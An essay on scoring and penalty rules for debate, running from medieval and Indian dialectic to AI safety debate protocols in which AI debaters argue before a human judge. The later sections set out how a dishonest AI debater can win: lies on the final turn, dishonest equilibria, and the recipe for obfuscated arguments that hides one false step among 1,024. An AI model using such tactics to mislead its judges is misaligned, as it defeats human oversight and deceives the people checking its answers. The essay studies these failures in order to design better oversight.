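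Moore and Hobbes explain in *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories* (1996) that "immediately" covers only patterns of argument that the participants recognise at once as valid. Mackenzie thought these patterns could be identified by observing whether people find it bizarre for someone to accept the premises and doubt the conclusion.

Karl could use the demand against Ruth as follows. The game allows only yes-or-no questions, and she may answer "yes", "no" or "no commitment".

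| Turn | Move | Ruth's commitments afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Karl asks whether the ferry left at six | (none) |
| 2 | Ruth says yes | left at six |
| 3 | Karl asks whether the harbour closed at 5.45 | left at six |
| 4 | Ruth says yes | left at six; closed at 5.45 |
| 5 | Karl asks whether a 5.45 closure means that the ferry did not leave at six | left at six; closed at 5.45 |
| 6 | Ruth says yes | left at six; closed at 5.45; if closed at 5.45, did not leave at six |
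| 7 | Karl demands that Ruth resolve the conflict | unchanged |
| 8 | Ruth withdraws "left at six" | closed at 5.45; if closed at 5.45, did not leave at six |

Ruth can still maintain that the ferry sailed, and she has faced no penalty for her mistake. Prakken notes that Mackenzie's game has no defined end and no winner. Moore later added a rule that a debater loses when his own thesis leaves his commitment store and his opponent's thesis enters it and stays there.

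The demand requires the speaker to restore consistency but lets them choose how. Ruth gave up the false statement because she is honest and the notice convinced her. If Karl had granted that the berth was empty and that a ferry stays in its berth when it does not sail, he could have met the same demand by withdrawing his true statement that the berth was empty. A judge therefore learns something from which statement a speaker gives up, especially when there is independent evidence about that statement.

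Mackenzie's game can also produce contradictions that nobody has stated. Because silence counts as consent, each of Ruth's answers enters Karl's store too. After turn 6 he holds the same three conflicting commitments, although he has only asked questions. Ruth could later demand that he resolve the conflict unless he disowned one of them first.

In *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*, Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003) found this fault by having two programs, Simon and Chris, argue about capital punishment under a version of Mackenzie's rules. The programs picked permitted moves at random while a third program refereed. In one debate Simon said that capital punishment was acceptable, Chris said that it was not, and Simon demanded that Chris resolve the contradiction between the two statements. Across four debates the rules permitted 258 moves,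 19 of which the researchers judged fallacious. They also judged 24 of the referee's 35 interventions inappropriate. Random play shows what the rules allow, and people would probably make such moves less often.

The researchers then wrote a version that recorded each speaker's assertions separately from what the speaker had accepted by silence. Asserting a claim now cancelled any earlier silent acceptance of its opposite. But after Simon had made his claim and Chris had denied it, Chris could still accuse Simon of holding both views because Simon had not objected to the denial. All three resolution demands in the new debates were of this kind, and Yuan and colleagues suggested allowing the demand only against assertions. Under that rule, Karl could still demand a resolution from Ruth, because she gave all three answers herself.

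Moore and Hobbes also tried Mackenzie's rules on people, who debated capital punishment through computer terminals after a short training session. The participants broke the rules fairly rarely and occasionally misused the resolution demand. Afterwards, none of them could accurately report what was in the commitment stores. The later computer version displayed the stores on screen throughout. Without such a display, a penalty for contradicting the record would partly punish people for bad memory.

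### Letting speakers take statements back

A player in Hamblin's game can withdraw a commitment without waiting for a demand, and can keep doing so indefinitely. Krabbe describes a dialogue in which one speaker agrees that a man is trustworthy, the other concludes that they must accept the man's statement, and the first replies that perhaps he is not trustworthy after all. Nobody can build an argument on premises that the other speaker may withdraw once their purpose becomes clear, so unrestricted withdrawal would make concessions "practically meaningless".

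A complete ban on retraction would defeat the purpose of the discussion, because a dispute can end in agreement only if one side gives up a claim or a doubt. Krabbe adds that someone who never retracts a statement, even in the face of cogent arguments, is hardly a reasonable participant. A ban is also unfair to speakers who make honest mistakes. Under Burley's rules, Ruth had to keep "six" for the rest of the exchange and accept whatever followed from it.

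Walton and Krabbe's answer was to use two kinds of dialogue. A permissive persuasion dialogue explores what the participants think and usually lets them change their minds. A rigorous persuasion dialogue settles what follows from their existing commitments and allows no withdrawals except the one that ends it. Within the permissive kind, Krabbe makes the cost of withdrawal depend on the type of statement:

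| What the speaker withdraws | Is it allowed? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The main thesis | Yes | The dispute about that thesis |
| A reason for the thesis | Yes, without explanation | The argument that relied on it |
| An ordinary concession | Yes, without explanation | Any argument of the speaker's own that uses the same statement |
| A presumption, which both sides accept until someone gives evidence against it | Yes, but the other side may ask why | The work of justifying the withdrawal |
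| A principle that the dialogue treats as fixed | No | A speaker who rejects it leaves the dialogue |

Peter's original argument was that John said the almanac predicted fine weather. When Peter gives up the almanac, he also loses John's report, because neither premise supports the conclusion without the other. He keeps his thesis and starts again with the weather reports. If Olga then asks whether John is trustworthy, her question is irrelevant, because Peter's argument no longer depends on John's word. Krabbe points out that when one reason is withdrawn, this rule should not remove others that support the claim independently.

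Concessions become harder to withdraw when both sides use them. In another of his examples, Wilma cites the almanac's forecast of a good skating season, and Bruce answers that the same almanac forecasts a storm. Wilma asks what makes the almanac reliable. Bruce replies that if it isn't reliable, she has lost her own evidence. She may still reject the almanac, but she then needs another argument, which she finds.

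A player must accept what his commitments imply or withdraw one of them, and one withdrawal can force others. If another argument supported the premise he gives up, he must also reject part of that argument. The withdrawal must succeed, so his remaining commitments must no longer imply the statement he gave up.

In Prakken's example of these rules, one player, Black, starts with f as a concession and later uses another statement, j, in his own argument. White argues for a claim, a, from f and j together, and Black grants that a follows from them. Black must now accept a or withdraw something, and he withdraws f. Withdrawing j would also have freed him from accepting a, but it would have damaged his own argument.

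When a speaker refuses to accept something that seems to follow from their commitments, the other side can demand a rigorous dialogue on that point alone. Suppose Ruth grants that the harbour closed at a quarter to six and that no boat leaves a closed harbour, but will not grant that the ferry did not leave at six. Karl demands a rigorous dialogue and wins it. The permissive dialogue resumes, and Ruth must now accept that the ferry did not leave at six. If she later wants to claim again that it did, she must also withdraw one of the concessions Karl used to refute that claim. If Karl had lost, the permissive dialogue would have continued from where it stopped.

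These losses suit honest mistakes because they fall on the argument that contained the mistake. Ruth loses "six" and whatever she built on it, but keeps her 45-minute walk, her arrival home at a quarter past six and her main claim. The losses do little to deter lies, because Karl can try out a false statement, benefit if nobody objects, and withdraw it if Ruth produces a photograph. For a similar reason, American perjury law limits when a witness may recant. In a contest, the rules need to make an early, honest concession worth more than trying to get away with a falsehood.

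### Scoring each turn so that concession pays

Under ordinary zero-sum scoring, where a judge picks one winner at the end, a debater who has lost the argument gains nothing by saying so. Any further reply, however dishonest, offers at least a small chance of winning. The AI researcher Abram Demski proposed a different scheme in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. The judge assesses each turn as it comes, on the assumption that nobody will refute it, and the scores accumulate:

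- A speaker who gives an apparently decisive rebuttal of the previous argument gains 1 point.
- The speaker whose argument was rebutted loses 2 points.
- A speaker who concedes, or says something unconvincing, scores 0 for that turn.

In Demski's example, a person has found a $100 bill and asks how to spend it. The first AI system recommends buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that does not allow pets, and recommends taking doughnuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second system gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. This convinces the judge again, so the first system gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second system then concedes, and each finishes with −1 points.

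The size of the penalty matters because the debate may end before anyone can answer a lie. Suppose that an opponent has soundly refuted a debater, who can concede for 0 points or give a false rebuttal that will convince the judge for the moment. After each turn the debate stops with probability p. If it continues, the opponent is certain to expose the false rebuttal, which costs the debater d points. The false rebuttal earns 1 point at once and costs d with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

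1 − (1 − p)d.

Conceding is better only if this is below zero, which means that d must be greater than 1/(1 − p).

| Chance that the debate stops after a turn | Value of lying if d = 1 | Value of lying if d = 2 | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.1 | −0.8 | 1.11 |
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | 1.43 |
| 50% | +0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | +0.7 | +0.4 | 3.33 |

A penalty of 1 would make each exchange zero-sum. Lying would then have an expected gain of p, the chance that the debate ends before the other side can answer, so a speaker would gain by lying whenever the debate might end early. A penalty of 2 is enough to deter lying if the debate is more likely than not to continue. No penalty works on a turn that the speaker knows is the last, because nobody can answer it. A designer who uses this kind of scoring should therefore keep the end unpredictable or give the other side a right of reply.

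Because points accumulate, a debater who has already lied once has no extra reason to lie again. The earlier loss is fixed, and the choice on the next turn is the same as if the debate had just begun. This helps honest speakers who have made mistakes. When Karl produces the harbour notice, Ruth loses 2 points. If she insists on six o'clock and Karl refutes her again, she loses 2 more. If she admits the mistake and shows that her walk and her arrival home put the departure at half past five, she rebuts Karl's claim that the ferry did not sail, so she gains 1 point and he loses 2.

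The penalty is still strict, since it is the same for Ruth's error as for a lie. A speaker can even lose points without making a mistake. If the kitten really was the best purchase, the first system gave a good answer and defended it successfully, but still finished below zero because it lost 2 points to a convincing bad objection and recovered only 1 with its reply.

The penalty can also deter honest objections. The formula above assumes that the opponent always exposes a false rebuttal and never defeats a true one. Suppose instead that the opponent refutes a false rebuttal with probability r, and misleads the judge into rejecting a true rebuttal with probability f. Ignoring anything won back later, lying is worse than conceding if d is greater than 1/((1 − p)r), and an honest objection is better than conceding if d is less than 1/((1 − p)f). With invented values of 0.1 for p, 0.8 for r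 and 0.4 for f, the penalty has to be between about 1.4 and 2.8, so 2 is suitable. If f rises to 0.6, the upper limit falls to about 1.9. A penalty of 2 would then lead an honest speaker to let a lie stand, because objecting would on average leave the speaker worse off than conceding.

Demski reaches a similar conclusion informally. He argues that the scoring pushes debaters towards honesty only if lying is more than twice as hard as telling the truth, and he accepts that some lies will not be that hard.

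### The case for zero-sum debate

Vojtěch Kovařík argued in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that debaters' rewards must be fully adversarial if people use debate to check whether an AI system's answers are safe. Otherwise, he warned, a debater has to weigh the benefit of exposing the opponent's flaws against the total reward the two share.

One of his examples, which Demski quotes, concerns a rule that makes both sides lose if the debate is inconclusive. A debater sees a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Under this rule, the debater does better to keep quiet, and the judge may approve a dangerous proposal. If confusion led to a draw instead, the debater would do better to mention the flaw.

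Demski's scheme has no penalty for confusion, but the warning still applies. A successful rebuttal gives one side 1 point and takes 2 from the other, so their combined score falls by 1. Two debaters who never criticise each other both finish on 0, which is better than the −1 that each received in the kitten debate. Demski compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain a little by hurting the other more, but both do better if neither does. He notes that his scheme differs in that debaters take turns and either can resign to avoid further losses.

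Resignation makes the behaviour of trained debaters hard to interpret. If both are honest and the first answer is right, the second debater should resign immediately. A debater who expects false but convincing replies to anything it says should also resign immediately, even if the first answer is wrong. The scheme may therefore have dishonest equilibria as well as its honest one, and their transcripts can look the same. Early resignations also leave little material for training debaters to answer dishonest objections, the skill the scheme most depends on.

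Demski sees one advantage of this scheme over zero-sum debate. If two debaters answer in turn and the first gives the best answer, the second can win only by lying. If a developer could reliably detect lies inside an AI system, penalising them would leave the second debater with no way to win. In Demski's scheme, the developer could penalise every lie because the second debater is free to concede. This advantage disappears if the rules require the two sides to propose different answers.

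Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned in the comments whether non-zero-sum scoring was needed. He agreed that a losing debater in a zero-sum game will keep arguing, but said this does not matter unless it lets the debater win. If the convincing replies in defence of false arguments eventually run out, a long enough debate gives the honest side the last word. Demski had been thinking of a harder case, in which even a true argument has a false rebuttal that convinces the judge. The two sides could then keep refuting each other, and whoever spoke last would win. A debater with no honest reply left would therefore rather keep arguing than accept certain defeat.

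Shah answered that Demski's scoring fails in this case. The first debater gives a false answer, and the second concedes because the first would answer an honest rebuttal with another convincing lie, and the second would lose 2 points. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem. Shah argued more generally that if every statement has a convincing rebuttal, nothing in the game distinguishes true statements from false ones, so no scoring based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium.

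Demski later added a note to his post conceding that he had given little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. Shah thought debate has to assume that convincing dishonest replies are not always available. Demski preferred the weaker assumption that they may always exist but are harder to find during training than honest ones. The calculation with p still shows why the penalty for conceding must be smaller than the penalty for being caught in a lie when scoring is turn by turn and the debate may stop early, but it gives no reason to replace a zero-sum debate that runs until the false side has nothing convincing left to say.

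## Deciding who must object to a falsehood and what silence means

A rule against lying can't be used to penalize a speaker until someone exposes the falsehood. If Karl falsely tells the judge that the crew went home early and nobody questions it, he goes unpunished. A designer therefore has to decide who must object, and what the judge should conclude when nobody does.

### The Nyāya points of defeat

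Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy concerned with reasoning, worked out detailed rules on this. Gautama, in *Gautama's Nyayasutras*, lists 22 points of defeat, and Vātsyāyana, a commentator of the fifth century, explains each of them. They fall into four rough groups:

| What goes wrong | Points of defeat |
|---|---|
| The speaker's position changes or conflicts with itself | Granting something that destroys the thesis; shifting to another thesis; contradicting the thesis; renouncing it; changing the reason for it; departing from a doctrine already accepted |
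| The argument is faulty or badly stated | Irrelevance; meaningless sounds; unintelligibility; incoherence; steps in the wrong order; a missing step; a superfluous step; repetition; a fallacious reason |
| The speaker cannot keep up | Failing to restate the opponent's argument; failing to understand it; having no answer; breaking off on a pretext |
| The speaker mishandles an objection | Admitting a fault and merely accusing the opponent of the same one; overlooking a fault; alleging a fault that does not exist |

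Vātsyāyana illustrates the first group with the stock argument that sound is not eternal because the senses perceive it, as they perceive a jar. The opponent answers that the senses also perceive universals, such as what all jars have in common, and that universals are eternal. If the speaker replies that the jar may be eternal too, he can no longer use it as his example. If he instead asks "Who says that Sound is non-eternal?", he has renounced his thesis.

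He might have a better reply. Universals are present everywhere and sounds are not, so he could say that anything the senses perceive is not eternal if it is not present everywhere. But adding a qualification to a reason after the opponent has attacked it counts as changing the reason, so he loses anyway. The rule stops a speaker from patching a bad argument indefinitely, but it also defeats an honest speaker who worded a good argument carelessly.

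Under two of the points in the last group, a speaker loses if he fails to charge his opponent with a point of defeat the opponent has incurred, or if he declares his opponent beaten when the opponent has done nothing wrong. With only the first rule, a speaker would be wise to object to everything, and with only the second, he would be wise to keep quiet unless he was certain. With both, he does best to object whenever he thinks a fault more likely than not, though if he has no idea, he will be wrong half the time whether he objects or not.

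When a speaker overlooks an opponent's fault, someone else has to notice the oversight. The opponent is unlikely to mention it, since he would be confessing his own fault. Vātsyāyana says that only the audience can point it out, when someone asks it who has lost. This works when the audience is made up of scholars who follow the argument better than the debaters do, but not in AI debate, where the judge knows less than either debater.

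Gautama also describes what happens when a speaker answers a bad objection poorly. Suppose he argues that sound is not eternal because effort produces it. The opponent objects that effort can also reveal something that already existed, as when someone removes a covering. The speaker could settle the matter by answering that nothing was hiding the sound beforehand. If he says only that the objection is as inconclusive as his own argument, the opponent can say the same of that reply, and the two continue accusing each other of the same fault. Gautama follows this exchange for six steps, and Vātsyāyana concludes that neither view has been established.

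### Truth-seeking discussion and contests for victory

Keating (2021), in *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*, explains that the Nyāya writers distinguished three kinds of debate. In discussion, two sides defend opposed claims by rational means in order to find the truth. In disputation, they also defend opposed claims, but they want to win and may use tricks. In wrangling, one side attacks without defending any claim of its own.

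Only some of the 22 points apply in discussion. A speaker still may not leave out a step of his argument, add a superfluous one or use a fallacious reason. Superfluous steps matter because they distract the hearer and keep him from seeing the truth. The commentators disagreed about whether the point against departing from an accepted doctrine also applies. Uddyotakara, writing in the sixth century, thought it did, while Jayanta, in the ninth, thought the text excluded only reasons that contradict the thesis.

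Jayanta was lenient towards honest mistakes. A participant in a discussion does not lose because he is briefly unable to answer. The others must point out his accidental errors so that they examine the subject fully, but the discussion then continues. He loses if he abandons his thesis. Under these rules, Ruth would have to correct her "six o'clock" and could then go on arguing that the ferry sailed.

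In disputation and wrangling, all 22 points apply, but speakers may also deliberately take an opponent's word in the wrong sense or raise an objection that rests on an irrelevant resemblance. Such a trick succeeds unless the opponent catches it, in which case the speaker who used it loses the debate.

The school defends such tricks in the *Nyāyasūtra* itself. As Prets (2003) translates it, disputation and wrangling protect the truth "just as thorns or branches are used for the protection of the seedlings". Vātsyāyana allowed debaters to seek victory to defend knowledge, but not for profit, honour or reputation. Jayanta added that fraudulent arguments can frighten honest people out of true beliefs, and that even a dispassionate person may sometimes use tricks to reassure them.

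Older advice was less scrupulous. Sasaki's *Dharmakīrti's Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic* translates a passage from an early medical handbook on how a physician should debate a weak opponent in front of an ignorant but friendly audience. According to the handbook, the physician should speak in long, tangled sentences, mock his opponent repeatedly, give him no chance to speak and tell him to study for another year.

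### Dharmakīrti's two grounds of defeat

The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti rejected both the long list and the tricks in his treatise *Vādanyāya*. He recognised only two grounds of defeat, one for each role. The proponent is at fault if he says things that do not help to prove his thesis. The opponent is at fault if he fails to point out a real defect in the proof, or points out something that is not a defect.

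He replied to the defence by thorns that, on the same reasoning, educated people could protect the truth by scratching and slapping their opponents, attacking them with weapons or setting them on fire. He thought the way to protect a truth was to state its proof and refute bad proofs of the opposite, since confusing an opponent may upset him but does not establish anything.

He also redefined winning. A proponent wins by making the truth understood, for the benefit of others, and an opponent wins by showing a real defect and so removing a mistaken belief. One side's fault therefore doesn't automatically make the other side win. Sasaki gives the case of a proponent who states a correct proof and an opponent who objects to it falsely. The proponent wins if he refutes the objection, but if he doesn't, nobody wins, because he has left the opponent's mistake uncorrected.

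Suppose, for illustration, that a proponent with a sound proof can answer a false objection in 70 debates out of 100. If silence counted as defeat, the opponent would wrongly win the other 30. Under Dharmakīrti's rule, those 30 have no winner. The opponent still has a reason to make the false objection, since an undecided debate is better for him than a lost one. The rule is also of limited use to courts and AI training processes, which usually need a decision.

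Nyāya writers defended their list and adopted some of Dharmakīrti's ideas. According to Shah's *Indian Logic Part 03*, Jayanta answered that Dharmakīrti's two grounds, properly understood, repeat the school's own general definition, and that the 22 points were only illustrations of it. Bhāsarvajña, a later member of the school, agreed that a dispassionate person should not seek victory, but he kept the thorns for debates provoked by someone who does want to win. Otherwise, he wrote, savage animals "such as Buddhists" would eat the sprouting knowledge of his pupils.

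Islamic disputation theory, called ādāb al-baḥth, relies more heavily on silence. A claimant offers a proof. A questioner may ask for support for a premise, argue that the proof fails, or offer a proof of the opposite. The claimant loses if he runs out of support for his claim, and the questioner loses if the proof reaches premises he accepts or cannot reasonably deny. A questioner who only asks for support does not have to prove anything, so a claimant who falls silent has failed to prove his claim, but the claim may still be true.

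### Three ways to judge a sum

Abram Demski tested several modern judging rules on a simple problem. Two AI debaters disagree about the sum of a long list of numbers, such as 14, 9, 21, 6, 12, 5, 17, 7, and the judge can add two numbers but no more. The honest debater says the total is 91, and the dishonest one says 92.

In principle the judge can find the truth by making the debaters split the list. The dishonest debater has to say what each half adds up to, and might answer 50 and 42. The honest debater challenges 42. The dishonest debater then splits that half into pairs, with sums of 17 and 25, and the honest debater challenges 25. The judge adds the two numbers in that pair, 17 and 7, and gets 24 instead of 25. The judge has checked three additions, and would need to check only ten for a list of 1,024 numbers. But the debaters will split the list only if the judging rule rewards them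 for it.

The judge votes for the answer that seems more likely. Early in training, neither debater is reliable. After adding the last pair, the judge knows that two of the eight numbers sum to 24, but that is not enough to work out the total. The other subtotals are claims by debaters the judge has no reason to trust, so splitting the list does not win votes.

Late in training, the judge trusts the debaters too much. If one debater chooses an answer first, it will usually choose the right one, so the judge will come to expect this and assume that the other debater's objections are false. Even a proven error by the first debater may look like a harmless mistake in a correct answer. This is fair to an honest debater that makes a mistake, but exposing a lie may then achieve nothing.

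Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, suggested assigning the two answers in advance, so that the order of speaking would not reveal which was likely to be true. Demski agreed that this would greatly reduce his objections to the rule.

Judges of school debates often treat a statement as true if nobody opposes it and as false if somebody refutes it, unless someone refutes the refutation. This favors whoever speaks last. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives the two halves of a sum as 50 and 41. The dishonest debater can use the final turn to say that the second half is 42, and because nobody can reply, the judge accepts the wrong total of 92.

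**Under one rule, the first debater to say something false loses.** A statement counts as false if the judge can see that it is wrong, perhaps with the opponent's help. If the judge sees no falsehood, the judge votes for the more likely answer. Demski first thought that this rule would train debaters to stay honest for longer and longer, but then he imagined a debate about the sum of eight numbers, which the judge cannot add. The first debater says "92" and refuses to explain, so nobody can show that the answer is false. The second says "91" and explains that the two halves of the list add up to 50 and 41. The first calls this a lie without saying which part is false, and wins because the judge expects first answers to be right.

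This rule, like a rule against any contradiction, rewards debaters for saying little, so it discourages them from giving the subtotals that would let the judge find the truth.

### What an unchallenged claim is worth

Paul Christiano, who had worked on OpenAI's debate experiments, told Demski that the value of silence depends on how many rounds remain. If no rounds remain, the judge should guess from what the debaters have said. If N + 1 rounds remain and neither debater challenges anything, the judge should assume that each could have defended every statement in an N-round debate.

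In the example, suppose the honest debater says that 91 is the sum of 50 and 41 while there is still time to split both halves into pairs. If the opponent does not object, the judge can accept the subtotals, because a false one would not have survived a challenge. On the final turn, the opponent's silence is not evidence that the subtotals are correct, because no time is left to split the halves.

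The proposal also gives debaters a reason to explain themselves. Christiano expected a debater whose support for its answer went unchallenged to beat one that gave no support. False support might succeed for a while, but opponents would learn to attack it.

He conceded that the assumption is wrong early in training, when debaters overlook obvious faults. Even for well-trained debaters, silence shows only that neither expects to gain much from a challenge in the time left. He said it was an open research question how much more a judge can infer from silence in longer debates.

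### Ceding or challenging an objection

OpenAI's 2019 rules asked debaters to respond to every objection. Barnes and colleagues had both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and then object to each other's claims. Each debater had to cede or challenge every objection to its own argument. A debater who ceded an objection added it to the argument, and one who challenged an objection had to be willing to stake the whole debate on it.

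One of the challenged objections became the subject of the next round, and whoever won that round won the debate. For instance, one dispute began with the dishonest debater's claim that there are nine primes up to 20 (there are eight), and took two more rounds to reach the claim about primes between 5 and 10. To be cautious, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

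Ceding suits a speaker who has made an honest error. When Karl objects that the ferry cannot have left at six, Ruth can cede the point and keep the rest of her argument. If she challenges the objection out of pride, she loses the whole argument because of a half-hour error. Under the Nyāya rule against changing one's reason, she would have lost either way.

If the debaters ceded every objection with rounds left, the judge had to conclude that each ceded objection would probably have succeeded and that nobody could have made an obvious successful objection to anything else. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was not the right way to reason.

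How a judge should interpret a concession depends on how debaters decide when to concede, which depends on how they expect the judge to interpret it. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and her opponent thinks of a poor objection that would succeed 15% of the time if debated. He should raise it, because 15% is better than his current 10%. Challenging it would lower her chance of winning to 85%, so if ceding it would leave her with 88%, she should cede. The judge then concludes that the objection was probably right, although it had only a 15% chance of succeeding in debate. That conclusion may lower her 88%, and if it falls below 85%, she should challenge the objection instead.

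The team later changed some of these rules, partly because a dishonest debater could keep sending the debate back to the same question. Under the new rules, debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic, and the debate ended when neither would do so.

### Which counterarguments should count

The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein (2001) studied a smaller problem, in which debaters cannot lie but can leave things out. Five experts each support one of two answers, and the correct answer is the one most of them support. Both debaters know all five experts' reports. The listener knows none and has time to hear only two. The 32 possible combinations of reports are equally likely, and the designer of the debate wants a rule that gives the wrong answer in as few of them as possible.

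If only one debater speaks, he can cite two of the five experts as supporters. A listener who accepts any two will be wrong in the ten cases where exactly two experts support the debater. A better rule divides the experts into a group of three and a group of two, and requires both citations to come from the same group. A debater with three supporters always has two in one group, so he never loses wrongly. With only two supporters, he wins wrongly in four of those ten cases.

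Hearing both sides does not automatically help. If the debaters each cite one expert at the same moment, the best rule makes the equivalent of five errors. If one speaks and the other replies, the best rule makes only three, but it has to be selective about replies:

| The first speaker cites | The second speaker wins only by citing |
|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
| Expert 2 | Expert 3 or 5 |
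| Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
| Expert 4 | Expert 2 or 5 |
| Expert 5 | Expert 1 or 4 |

Suppose the first speaker cites expert 1 and the second replies with expert 4. Although each has cited one expert, the first speaker wins, because the second would have cited expert 2 if he could, so the listener can infer that expert 2 supports the first speaker. The rule picks the wrong winner in only three cases. The first speaker wins wrongly when his only supporters are experts 1 and 2 or experts 3 and 4, and he loses wrongly when they are experts 1, 3 and 5.

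If any truthful reply were enough to defeat the first speaker, he would win only when all five experts agreed with him, and the listener would be wrong in 15 cases. Silence is informative in this model because the rule specifies in advance which reply is needed, and the second speaker always knows whether he can give it. But an honest debater often does not know whether a false argument has a good reply, or what that reply would be.

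### Flaws that the honest side cannot find

Suppose Karl claims that the captain was ashore all evening and that, if he was, the ferry did not sail. Karl concludes that the ferry did not sail. Ruth saw it leave, so she knows that at least one of his claims is false, but she doesn't know where the captain was. If he was ashore, someone else took the boat out and the second claim is false; otherwise the first is. She has to guess which to attack, and if she thinks each is equally likely to be the false one, she should expect to guess wrong half the time.

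Under the Nyāya rules, she could lose for censuring a true claim or for overlooking a false one. Under the 2019 rules, the debate would move to the claim she picked, and Karl would win if it was true. She doesn't know something that Karl's argument depends on, and he need not know it either, but she has not lied or reasoned badly.

OpenAI's researchers found a general recipe for making an obfuscated argument. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks any statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then supports each of them in the same way, using new statements that are also about 50% likely. After ten rounds, the argument rests on 1,024 statements, only one of which is false. An honest debater that has to guess at every branch has one chance in 1,024 of reaching it. A judge who checks a statement at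 random will almost certainly find it true.

The difficulty can come from the subject itself as well as from a deliberate recipe. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number known to have smaller factors, but nobody has published them. A dishonest debater could choose a dividing point and claim both that no prime factors lie below it and that none lie above it. At least one claim must be false, but to be sure of picking a false one, the honest debater would need information about the factors that nobody knows how to compute.

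Barnes and colleagues describe a version that defeats the splitting method used for sums. Two debaters count the numbers in a very long range that have some property. They can count exactly in short ranges but can only estimate in longer ones. The dishonest debater claims a total 8 too high and divides the excess between the two halves. The honest debater cannot tell by estimating which half is wrong, so it picks one at random, and the process repeats. After ten splits, the expected excess in the remaining range is 8/1,024, or less than one hundredth. By the time the range is short enough to count, the dishonest debater's figure for it is almost certainly correct.

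The problem also occurred in practice when Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was sure that, without friction, they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she wrote an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. As the honest debater, she was fairly confident this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. The team later concluded that it could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question it had been using.

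Letting the honest debater say "I don't know which step is wrong, but one of them is" doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. Every step the judge checks in the correct argument will be true, but so will almost every step in the obfuscated one. An experienced physicist may sense that an argument is suspiciously messy but will find that hard to prove to a layperson. Cross-examining earlier copies of the dishonest debater doesn't help, because they don't know where the flaw is.

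This undermines the theoretical results for debate, which assumed that the honest side could always find the faulty step. Without that assumption, the researchers thought that debate could settle only questions in a much smaller class called MA, where the whole proof is short enough for a debater to write out and a judge to check. Longer arguments would be trustworthy only if a few mistakes did not invalidate them, which some later protocols require.

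## Setting the penalty for an exposed falsehood

Lying carries no risk unless the speaker loses something when an opponent finds a flaw and shows it to the judge. A strict penalty punishes Ruth's half-hour error as heavily as Karl's lie. If the penalty is too small, Karl will lie anyway, and if it is too large, Ruth may decide it is safer to say nothing. Whether any penalty avoids both outcomes depends largely on how often honest speakers are wrong.

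### When a workable penalty exists

Suppose a lie gains the speaker g, the opponent exposes it with probability q, and an exposed falsehood costs L. On average the lie is worth g − qL, so lying does not pay if

L > g/q.

An honest statement is worth b to its speaker, who is mistaken with probability h. The opponent exposes mistakes with the same probability q. On average the statement is worth b − hqL, so honest speech still pays if

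L < b/(hq).

A penalty can satisfy both conditions only if g/q is less than b/(hq), which simplifies to gh < b and so doesn't depend on the exposure rate q. If the opponent gets better at exposing falsehoods, a smaller penalty deters liars, but the largest penalty that honest speakers can bear also falls.

With invented values of 1 for g, 0.2 for b and 0.5 for q, the limits are:

| Honest error rate (h) | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below | Workable penalties |
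|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 8 | 2 to 8 |
| 10% | 2 | 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | None |
| 30% | 2 | 1.3 | None |

Even a workable penalty is harsh on speakers who make honest mistakes. At a penalty of 2, a speaker whose honest mistake is exposed loses ten times what the statement was worth to him. If the penalty deters every lie, it falls only on honest speakers. A designer should therefore set it near the bottom of the workable range.

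The model assumes that speakers know these figures and act on averages. Its more important assumption is that opponents expose lies and mistakes equally often. If they expose half of all lies but only a quarter of honest mistakes, penalties between 2 and about 2.7 work even at an error rate of 30%. But opponents may also expose lies less often than mistakes, since a careful liar like Karl chooses statements that nobody can check. If they expose a fifth of lies and half of honest mistakes, the penalty must exceed 5, and no penalty works once the honest error rate reaches 8%.

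In the basic model, a liar keeps the gain from a lie even after it is exposed. If the judge instead disregards exposed falsehoods, the liar loses that gain, and an honest speaker loses the value of a mistaken statement. The highest error rate at which a penalty can work then rises from 20% to 33%.

Wrongful exposure does more damage than honest error. If the judge wrongly treats a tenth of true statements as false, then at an error rate of 5%, the largest penalty that honest speakers can bear falls from 8 to about 1.7, which is too little to deter lies. Automated graders can make this mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a program that compares an answer with a list of accepted wordings may reject a valid answer missing from the list.

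### How a penalty affects silence and hedging

Speakers are surer of some statements than of others, and a penalty affects the doubtful ones first. Suppose a true statement earns 1, a false one costs L and silence earns nothing. A speaker whose confidence in a statement is c expects to earn c − (1 − c)L by making it. This is above zero only if

c > L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a false statement | Confidence needed before speaking pays |
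|---|---|
| 0 | Any |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If Ruth is 70% sure that the ferry left at six, she will say so at a penalty of 2 and keep quiet at a penalty of 3. She could also hedge by saying that it left between five and seven. If she is 99% sure of that, and it would earn 0.5 if true, hedging is better for her once the penalty exceeds about 0.7. The ferry actually left at half past five, so hedging helps the judge by replacing a false statement with a true one. If Ruth had been right about the time, hedging would have given the judge less information.

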